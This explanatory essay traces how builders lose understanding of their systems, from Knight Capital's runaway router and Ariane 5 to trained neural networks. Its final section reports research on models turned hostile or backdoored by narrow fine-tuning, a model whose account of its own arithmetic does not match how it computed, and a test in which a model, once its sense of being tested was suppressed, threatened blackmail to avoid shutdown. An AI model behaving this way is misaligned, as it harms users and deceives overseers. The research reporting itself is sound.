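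Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. No automatic control stopped orders when the firm passed a limit. Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common first step when a system fails, but the incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

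Like the apprentice with his axe, Knight's staff acted on a wrong idea of what kept the process going, and their action multiplied it. But the apprentice didn't know the word that would stop the broom, whereas Knight's technicians may have had a way to stop their system. The SEC criticised Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which suggests that they could have disconnected it. They tried to understand the fault first, which is sensible when a fault does no harm in the meantime, but during these 45 minutes it would have been better to disconnect the system without knowing what was wrong.

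The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. The order also describes an earlier incident, in October 2011, when a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send out wrong orders.

### Feedback, copying, speed and interaction

In the TFTP bug and the Morris worm, a process produced more of what had started it, which engineers call positive feedback. Duplicate messages congested a network and made further messages late, and extra worms slowed a machine so that more worms could escape the check. Knight's router instead lacked negative feedback, a signal that grows as the work gets done and finally stops it. The counter in Power Peg had provided that signal until a change in 2005 cut it off. This fault, which the apprentice's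 broom shares, is hard to notice beforehand because the code runs normally until it should stop.

Programs are also easy to copy, and each copy has the same faults. The worm copied itself. The faulty TFTP rule spread to every program whose author followed the 1981 text, and each of those programs had to be corrected separately, which is how curl could still have the bug more than 21 years after RFC 1123. At Knight, old code on one server was enough to cause a crisis, and the attempted repair brought the same code back into use on seven more.

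The faster a fault acts, the more harm it does before anyone can respond. If something doubles every *d* minutes and people need *T* minutes to act, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* before they do. For a process that doubles every ten minutes, a response that takes two hours comes after 12 doublings, when there is 4,096 times as much to deal with. Responding in one hour would reduce this to 64 times. Knight's losses did not grow in this way, because the router sent orders at a limited rate, but that rate was still far too high for people to investigate at their own pace. Wiener worried about this gap between human and machine time scales.

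The fourth cause, interaction, explains why reading every line did not help. Three conditions had to hold on Knight's eighth server: the old Power Peg code was still there, its counter no longer worked, and new orders carried its flag. Without the old code, the flag would have started nothing. With a new flag, Power Peg would have stayed dormant, and with a working counter, it would have stopped when each order was complete. A reviewer who looked at the changes one at a time could have approved each of them. The TFTP rules are similar, because the loop occurs only if both sides respond to duplicates, so changing one side stops it.

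Testing every combination of a program's features is rarely possible. A program with 20 features that can each be on or off has 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, without counting differences in the order of events or the delay of messages. So a person can understand what each part of a system does without being able to predict what the whole will do. Even the parts become hard to follow as a program ages and the people who wrote it leave. By 2012, Power Peg had been out of use for nine years.

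### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Another instrument suggested the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these failures was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see.

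Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that trouble in one place spreads before anyone can intervene. The two properties are independent. Perrow thought of a university as complex but loosely coupled, since its departments affect one another in unplanned ways but can usually postpone decisions. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. He put nuclear power stations high on both scales, and argued that in such systems several small failures will eventually combine into an accident. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

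Perrow was pessimistic about remedies. An added safety device is one more part that can interact with the others. He thought reorganising the staff wouldn't solve the problem either, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to investigate and improvise, while operators of a tightly coupled one need to carry out a drilled response at once, under central direction. An organisation whose system has both properties cannot fully do both, and Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

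Knight's router fits Perrow's description well. The failure combined a missed server, a reused flag, a displaced counter and unread e-mails, and it produced 1,500 trades a second. The technicians improvised, as a complex fault requires, but the losses were growing so fast that they needed a rehearsed response. The TFTP bug also involves an unplanned interaction, but the coupling is much looser, so the transfer usually just takes more traffic than it should. The Morris worm fits less neatly because Perrow was concerned with systems that people were trying to run safely, and the worm was an intruder.

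A group at the University of California, Berkeley, which included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They observed work on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station, where serious accidents were much rarer than the hazards would suggest. They called these high-reliability organisations. In a 1987 article on carriers, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, they described a crew that changed how it worked to suit the situation. In quiet periods, officers gave orders down the chain of command. When planes were landing in quick succession, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. Crew members also watched one another's work and had overlapping duties.

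If this is right, managers can escape Perrow's dilemma, because the same people can follow a drill at one moment and improvise at another. Doing both takes constant training and a willingness to report mistakes. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed these ideas further, wrote about a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

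The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two accounts in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more near-accidents than the optimistic view had led him to expect. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring made it ring the signal for pilots to take off. They were about to do so in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop. Sagan reads episodes like this as support for Perrow, because a safety device interacted with the rest of the system in a way nobody had planned. This episode also gives some support to the optimistic view, because someone checked and acted in time.

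Both accounts are hard to test. Perrow did not say how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period does not refute him, and it is easy to call a system complex once it has failed. The Berkeley group chose organisations that had done well, so it is hard to know whether others with the same habits had done badly. A carrier is also not much like Knight's router. Its crew practises the same landings every day, and a pilot who cannot land can usually fly round and try again. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. Controllers keep planes far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake about one of them.

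The Knight accident supports the Berkeley group's view on one important point. The SEC thought that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the accident, and so could a routine that brought the 97 e-mails to someone's attention. These are simple, ordinary precautions, so it is hard to call the accident inevitable. But a double check would have found only the missing code on that one server. It would not have revealed that Power Peg could no longer stop, and some other mistake could have triggered that fault later. A limit that blocked further orders once the firm's position passed a set amount would have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg, because it loosens the coupling between a fault in the router and the firm's money.

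## Why do builders stop understanding their own software?

In 2012 Knight Capital's staff could have read every line of Power Peg, but apparently none of them knew that it could no longer stop. Organisations often lose this kind of knowledge while keeping all their code. Computer scientists were already worried about this in the 1970s, when some programs had grown so large that nobody could say how they would behave, yet people still relied on the results.

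### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, devoted a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs. He had already made much of the argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), an article for *Science*. In the article he approved of Dendral, a chemistry program, and Mathlab, a mathematics program, because each rested on an explicit theory. Unless Mathlab had a programming error, a user who disputed its result was disputing mathematics that anyone could look up. But governments and armies relied on programs that had no such theory, such as the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams had pieced these together over many years from whatever techniques made them work, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs were used.

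Weizenbaum thought that, as a result, people made decisions by rules nobody knew explicitly, and could not change those rules because a substantial change to a system nobody understands will probably break it. He recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no such author, so people had no one to argue with or hold responsible.

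The 1976 chapter quotes Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction that several programmers would modify the same program independently, each testing it on different examples. The program would become more effective, but none of them would understand all of it. Minsky pointed out that it then makes little sense to say that a program does only what its programmer told it to, because there is no single programmer. This is a problem for Arthur Samuel's view that a machine's apparent intentions come from the person who wrote its instructions, because a program built this way has dozens of programmers, none of whom intended what the whole program does.

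Elsewhere in the book, in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe, with more absolute authority than any emperor. The two descriptions are compatible, because even a lawgiver who is obeyed to the letter may not know what thousands of laws require in combination.

Weizenbaum's evidence was thin. Much about the military systems was secret, so his readers had to take his word that nobody understood them. The one accident he described in the article, a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons in 1971, could have happened in a program that its author understood well. The book's most striking example of obedience is the secret bombing of Cambodia. Pentagon computers turned genuine reports of the raids into false ones, and senior officials who could see the secret reports believed what they read because it came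 from a computer. But people had deliberately programmed the falsification, so the episode shows misplaced trust rather than lost understanding.

He was more persuasive about why people cannot simply stop using such systems. In a passage that Edge reproduces, he observes that a computer becomes indispensable once an organisation has built so much around it that removing it would be fatal to the organisation. This can happen even if the organisation managed well before the computer arrived.

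### Incomprehensible to whom?

Weizenbaum did not expect anyone to understand a program completely. On a page of the book that his granddaughter Natalie quotes on her blog, he says that we always understand things at a certain level. An actuary uses mathematics without knowing its foundations, and people count out change without knowing the axioms of arithmetic.

His student Ronni Rosenberg took up that question in her master's thesis at MIT, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980). She argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. The clerks can predict what it will do, but they could not change it with the intended effect.

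Her example of a huge system that people could nevertheless understand was MACSYMA, which solved problems in calculus. Suppose a user asks it for the integral of *x* cos *x* and gets *x* sin *x* + cos *x*. The user can check this by differentiating the answer:

sin *x* + *x* cos *x* − sin *x* = *x* cos *x*

This is the original expression, so the user knows the answer is right without reading any of MACSYMA's code. Rosenberg credited this to the mathematical theory, which existed independently of the program.

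Banking had no such theory. When designers began to computerise the Bank of America in the late 1960s, they found that no complete set of rules governed its work, because staff handled unusual transactions informally, case by case. The bank had to establish rules for the programmers to write down, which made its decisions less personal. A user of a system like this could follow every rule and still not know whether the rules solved the bank's original problem. Rosenberg counted this as another kind of incomprehensibility, which better code would not fix.

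She also argued that people who use a system they cannot understand come not only to rely on it but to trust it without justification. They can either redo the computer's work themselves or accept its output, and redoing it is rarely practical. She quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, as saying that a man on a salary cannot afford to spend a week on something a computer can do in five minutes.

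Rosenberg worked from the literature and conversations with computer scientists, and did not measure how often such trust is misplaced. A British case later showed how much harm it can do. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and a sub-postmaster had little chance of finding such evidence from a terminal in a shop. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had known about some of the bugs for years, so they understood the system better than the people it was used against.

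### Changes accumulate

László Belady of IBM and Meir Lehman of Imperial College London studied large programs after their release and stated a law of continuing change in *The Characteristics of Large Systems*: people keep changing a system that is in use until they judge it cheaper to freeze it and rebuild it. They change it because the conditions in which they use it change, and because using it gives them ideas for further uses. Rosenberg suggested that nobody should modify a system whose design made no reliable provision for modification, such as the federal social security system, though she admitted that such simple rules were of little use in practice. When legislators change benefits, programmers have to change the system to match.

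Belady and Lehman explain that altering a few lines is nearly always quicker and cheaper than rebuilding, so each decision to patch is sensible on its own. But the changes are largely unrelated, and a long series of them degrades the program's structure. Even repairs have this effect. Replacing a worn brake pad restores a car to its original design, but software does not wear out, so fixing a fault changes the design and leaves colleagues' knowledge of that part slightly out of date. Rosenberg adds that patches stay partly because programmers find tracking down a bug interesting and reorganising the program afterwards tedious, and because employers reward them for getting a system running again.

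IBM wrote the operating system OS/360 for its mainframe computers in the 1960s. A member of the board that controlled changes to it recalled in Communications of the ACM that the original concepts were clear and fitted in a small notebook. Then one project after another asked for exceptions. The documentation grew rapidly, few people kept reading it, and following all the changes became virtually impossible.

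Belady and Lehman also found that programmers handled about 11 modules (separate sections of the program) a day on OS/360 throughout its life, and about eight a day on a military stock control system. These rates held steady despite better programming languages and methods. The limit may have been how fast people could understand the system, but the figures don't prove this. IBM's programmers were changing OS/360 every day, which counts against Weizenbaum's claim that such systems, including large operating systems, become immune to change. His claim is more plausible for changes to a system's basic organisation.

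Lehman extended his list to eight laws. According to one, a system grows more complex unless people work to prevent it. According to another, the people responsible for a system lose their familiarity with it if a release adds too much. These are generalisations from case histories, and they have exceptions. Lehman's work implied that growth should slow as complexity rises, but Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported in 2000 that the core of the Linux operating system had been growing faster and faster. Much of the new code consisted of drivers, which operate devices such as disks or network cards and seldom depend on one another. A program can therefore grow a lot without becoming much harder to understand, as long as the new parts do not affect the old ones.

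### Interactions multiply

When parts do affect one another, the number of cases to think about grows much faster than the program. If a program has *n* settings that can each be on or off independently, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of settings and 2ⁿ combinations of all of them:

| Settings | Pairs | Combinations | Time to try them all at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 1 second |
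| 20 | 190 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 435 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 780 | about 1 trillion | 35 years |
| 60 | 1,770 | about 1 quintillion | 37 million years |

Every new on/off setting doubles the number of possible combinations, so a company that adds one setting a month has 4,096 times as many combinations after a year, even if each setting took only a few hundred lines of code.

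This is why Belady and Lehman expected inspection and testing to work well on local faults and poorly on faults from interactions across the whole system. A programmer's understanding has the same limit, since nobody can think through a trillion cases. Most combinations are harmless because most settings don't interact, but someone has to know which ones do, and that knowledge is often not in the code.

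### The knowledge leaves with the people

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that this knowledge was the main product of programming, and that the code was secondary. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he called this knowledge the program's theory. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

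Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular computer. One group had written a good compiler, and another group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second group was highly motivated, had the annotated code, full documentation and long written discussions of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. Yet several of their major proposals made no use of facilities that were already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. They instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

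With that help, the second group built the compiler they wanted. Other programmers in their organisation later took it over without guidance from the original authors. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

Another of Naur's cases is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

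Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results for years, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He held that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that new programmers have to work alongside people who already have it, much as a music student learns an instrument under a teacher. If none of those people are left, he thought it better to discard the code and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

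He argues that documentation alone cannot convey a theory, because having one involves seeing which new situations resemble old ones, and nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can for faces or tunes. But people can learn to recognise a face from photographs, without rules and without meeting the person, and documentation can include plenty of examples. His cases support only the weaker conclusion that good documentation was not enough for two particular systems.

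The Morris worm is a partial counterexample. Within days of its release, strangers with no documentation and no help from Morris had worked out what the code did, though it was tiny compared with Naur's monitoring system. They had less success working out the reasons behind it, and Eugene Spafford's explanation of why one worm in seven skipped the check for other copies is an inference. Code is a complete record of a program's instructions, but it usually leaves out what the programmer feared, assumed or decided against, which a later programmer needs to know before changing it. Starting again, as Naur advised, has a drawback for the same reason. An old program contains corrections for unusual cases that nobody has recorded elsewhere, and the new team will have to discover those cases for themselves.

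Weizenbaum compared programming to writing an essay, in which an author puts down "because" and then finds that he does not know the reason. People often write programs to understand a problem, so someone who takes over finished code, whether from a colleague or an AI model, has not done the work that taught its author about the problem.

### Useful systems that nobody understands

This lack of understanding may not matter very much. In the letters pages of *Communications of the ACM* in 2023, W. B. Langdon responded to Matt Welsh's claim that nobody understands how large AI models work. Langdon replied that no person or team understands the largest conventional systems either, which can exceed a billion lines of code. Staff come and go, so neither the original programmers nor the current maintainers fully understand these systems, yet people all over the world use and benefit from them every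 day. Welsh answered that programmers can at least inspect ordinary source code directly, by hand or with analysis tools, which he thought was impossible for an AI model.

Both can be right about ordinary software. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 139 years to read a billion lines. But they could look up any part when they needed it, as investigators did after the Knight accident.

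Langdon gives a good reason to think that a system can be useful even if nobody understands all of it. Weizenbaum accepted that the patchworks worked, and even that programmers kept improving them, but he objected that nobody could answer for the systems' decisions. That can remain true of a system that brings large economic benefits. The benefits also come mostly from using a system in familiar conditions, as they did for the bakers who knew nothing of yeast.

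Builders have found several substitutes for understanding a whole program. One is to divide it into modules that affect one another only through interfaces, which are agreed ways of requesting something from a module and getting a result. Suppose a program has 40 on-off settings, ten in each of four modules. If the modules interact only through their interfaces, programmers can study each one separately and consider 4 × 2¹⁰, or 4,096, combinations instead of about a trillion. This reduction is probably the main reason very large programs are possible.

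Features that affect every module reduce the saving. Adding ten such settings gives each module 20 to handle, and the total rises to 4 × 2²⁰, or about 4.2 million. hpc.social's *Large software systems* discusses an essay by Sean Goedecke that gives everyday examples, such as policy controls and translation into other languages. Once a product has policy controls, its developers must build one for each new feature. Business customers often ask for things like policy controls and translation, so a successful product tends to accumulate them.

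Tests preserve some of what departed programmers knew. If a programmer writes a test to check that an invoice total is never negative, the test will fail when a newcomer who has never heard of that rule breaks it years later. But tests only cover expectations that somebody thought to write down.

Organisations also depend on experts who each know part of the system well. *Working at the Center of the Cyclone* (IT Revolution, 2018), a summary of a conference talk, reports that automation has increased the demand for people who can understand these systems and step in, often under intense pressure. These experts do well when a fault stays inside the part they know, or when there is time to bring several of them together. At Knight, the fault extended beyond the part the technicians knew, and there was no time to bring in others.

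These substitutes can all fail together, as they did on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. It converted a measurement related to sideways speed into a whole number that could not exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near that limit, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and picked up sideways speed much faster. Less than a minute into the flight, the measurement exceeded the limit and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had already failed in the same way, and the rocket swerved and broke up.

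The module did what it had always done, and its interface had not changed. Nobody had tested the unit with a simulation of Ariane 5's flight path. The part of the software that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The inquiry found that the Ariane 4 engineers had knowingly left this number unprotected because they had good reason to think it could not get too large. Their reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but it was not recorded in the source code.

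## What changes when a program is trained and not written?

The Ariane 4 engineers had a reason for leaving their number unprotected. In a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, most of the numbers have no such reason behind them, because a training procedure, not an engineer, set them through a long series of small corrections. The developers can read every number in the finished program and still not know what the program will do.

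### How training works

A neural network is a very large formula. It multiplies its inputs, such as the words of a question in numerical form, by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this through many layers. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. To improve the outputs, developers need examples, a measure of error, and a rule for changing the weights to reduce the error.

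The usual rule is gradient descent. The smallest possible case, with invented numbers, has two inputs and no curve:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The output is 1.0 − 0.2, or 0.8. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each weight, which is 2 × (output − right answer) × input. That is −0.8 for the first weight and −0.4 for the second. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the error, so the rule raises each weight by a small fraction of its slope's size. If the fraction is one twentieth, the weights become 0.54 and −0.18. The output is now 1.08 − 0.18, or 0.90, and the squared error has fallen to 0.01.

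A language model learns in the same way from text. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61, and if a correction raises the probability to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. The computer works out a slope for each of the model's billions of weights, adjusts each weight slightly, and moves on to more text. Developers then train the model further to make it answer questions helpfully. Anyone with access can also fine-tune it, which means training it on a smaller set of examples to change a particular behaviour.

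Networks usually have far more weights than they need to represent what they learn. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains that the surplus helps gradient descent, because a network that would otherwise get stuck with a mediocre set of weights has more directions in which to improve.

### What the developers know

Developers know the architecture (the number of layers and how they connect), the training data and the training procedure. They wrote the training program and can read it like any other code. They can also run the finished network as often as they like and record every number it calculates.

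A neural network's weights are opaque. Arthur Samuel's checkers program also adjusted its weights, but he had supplied the list of features, so he knew which feature, such as mobility, each weight applied to. Nobody gives a neural network such a list. Someone who read all of the roughly 32 billion weights in Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would learn almost nothing, because a single weight, such as 0.0173 in the fortieth layer, has no meaning on its own.

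Looking at whole neurons helps only so much, because a single artificial neuron typically does several seemingly unrelated jobs, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Researchers think this happens partly because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. A programmer therefore could not remove one piece of knowledge by finding and deleting the line that contains it.

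This also limits how developers can change a network. In ordinary software they can often repair one module and leave the others alone. They usually change a network by training it again, which can alter weights that many other abilities depend on. Fine-tuned language models keep most of their abilities, but the developers do not choose what changes. Erden overstates the loss in saying that new training completely destroys what a network knew before, unless the developers mix in old examples.

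### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues came across a striking case by accident. They released their findings in February 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*, and an extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. Nothing in the examples mentioned security or expressed an opinion about people.

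The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, as intended, while the original model rarely did. But its answers to ordinary questions had changed as well. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers asked eight such questions many times and had another AI model score the answers for harm. About 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in this way, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

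Three comparisons narrowed down the cause:

| Training examples | Broadly hostile answers? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, given without warning | Yes |
| Secure code for the same requests | No |
| Compliance with openly harmful requests | No |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | No |

The last row is the most informative because its code is the same as in the first. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the examples seem to show. Someone who gives flawed code to a person who trusts them is probably malicious, but someone who gives it to a teacher who wants an example probably isn't. The third row shows that the effect differs from removing a model's safety training. The insecure-code model still usually refused openly harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

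Training data other than code can have the same effect. The researchers also told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, and it often chose numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. This model also gave hostile answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training examples. Other groups trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got such answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

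In another version of the experiment, the fine-tuned model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Somebody who tested it without the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Power Peg similarly ran only when its flag was set, but a programmer at Knight could have searched the code for everything the flag turned on, and there is no comparable way to search a network's weights.

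The eight questions were chosen for the purpose, and Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Most of the training sets also came at least partly from other AI models, so it is less clear how often ordinary human mistakes would have the same effect.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

The finding surprised even researchers in the field, according to Betley and colleagues. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes later work by another group. It reports that the group asked AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey whether narrow harmful training would cause broader misalignment, and that the experts failed to predict the result. Such a survey is better evidence than anyone's memory of being surprised, though the post is a second-hand account.

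Researchers have since offered several explanations. The most popular is that many kinds of bad behaviour share some internal activity in the network, so training that strengthens it for code strengthens it everywhere. One group identified a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthened, and others found a direction in a model's internal activity that they could suppress to reduce the hostile answers. A related explanation is that gradient descent tends to find the general solution because it fits the training examples better. Intelligibberish reports that later work found that a generally harmful model reached a lower error on those examples than one that was harmful only in the narrow task.

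In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. Before any harmful training, they recorded the original model's internal activity on each of 822 questions and measured how far it was from the average activity on the training prompts. After training, questions closer to the training prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions always drew more harmful answers. In the same models before training, it averaged −0.07.

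This is a limited advance in prediction. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so a forecast for a single question would be less reliable. The measure also predicts where the harm will be worst, but not whether any will occur. The secure and insecure code in the original experiment answered the same 6,000 requests, so a distance that depends only on the requests is the same for both. Yet only the insecure code made the model hostile.

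Their evidence against the older explanations is stronger. Rewriting training examples in another format, such as medical advice in the form of code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its answers worse.

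Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a smaller model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model turned hostile in the first stage, but about 40 safe examples reversed this, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did make the model hostile again. They studied only one base model, so the details may not carry over to others, but the experiment shows how a result can depend on a feature of the data that the researchers had not thought about.

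Since February 2025 developers have learned that narrow training can have broad effects. They can partly explain these effects and can often reduce them with a little more training on good examples. They learned most of this by running the experiment first, as Samuel did with his oscillating weights.

### How a model adds two numbers

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Because single neurons have several functions, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only in particular contexts and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

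For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted the result of a change nobody had tried.

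Researchers also traced how a language model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and gets something near 92. Another set uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

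The researchers think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating training text in which people explained their own methods. Nothing in that process makes the explanation match the model's own calculation. A user who checked the explanation would find every step arithmetically correct and have no reason to suspect that the model had calculated the answer differently.

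The feature for last digits of 6 and 9 also appeared in places with no obvious connection to sums. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This reuse is efficient, but a change made to improve sums could also alter references. Similar sharing may help explain how training on code can affect advice about marriage.

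Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe are the successes, and even in those they explain only a small part of what the model did. They warn that the gaps are still "unacceptably large" for anyone who wants to guarantee that a powerful model is safe. Finding no sign of deception with this method is only weak evidence that there is none, because the method could easily have missed it.

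### Words a model does not write

By July 2026 Anthropic had the Jacobian lens, a method that is simpler to use and covers more of a model's behaviour. It estimates which words the activity at a middle layer makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

At each layer, the network's activity for a token is a long list of numbers, *h*. A slight change to *h* changes the activity at the final layer, which determines the model's next words. The researchers measured this effect over a thousand prompts and averaged it:

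*J* = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in *h*)

*J* is a table of numbers that converts activity at the middle layer, *h*, into its average effect at the end. The model has another fixed table, *W*, that turns final activity into a score for each word. The lens calculates *W* × *J* × *h*, apart from some rescaling, and lists the words with the highest scores. Averaging picks out the words that the activity tends to make the model produce in general, not only those it produces on this occasion.

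Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the lens detects a pattern for it partway through the model's computation. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the patterns the lens detects make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. Without them, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of a passage, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

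The lens can reveal things that are hard to learn from a model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's e-mails and found that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words and a few similar patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Suppressing them may have disturbed the model in other ways too. Still, the result suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on signs that the situation was a test, and that a developer who read only its answers would have wrongly predicted how it would behave in a real office.

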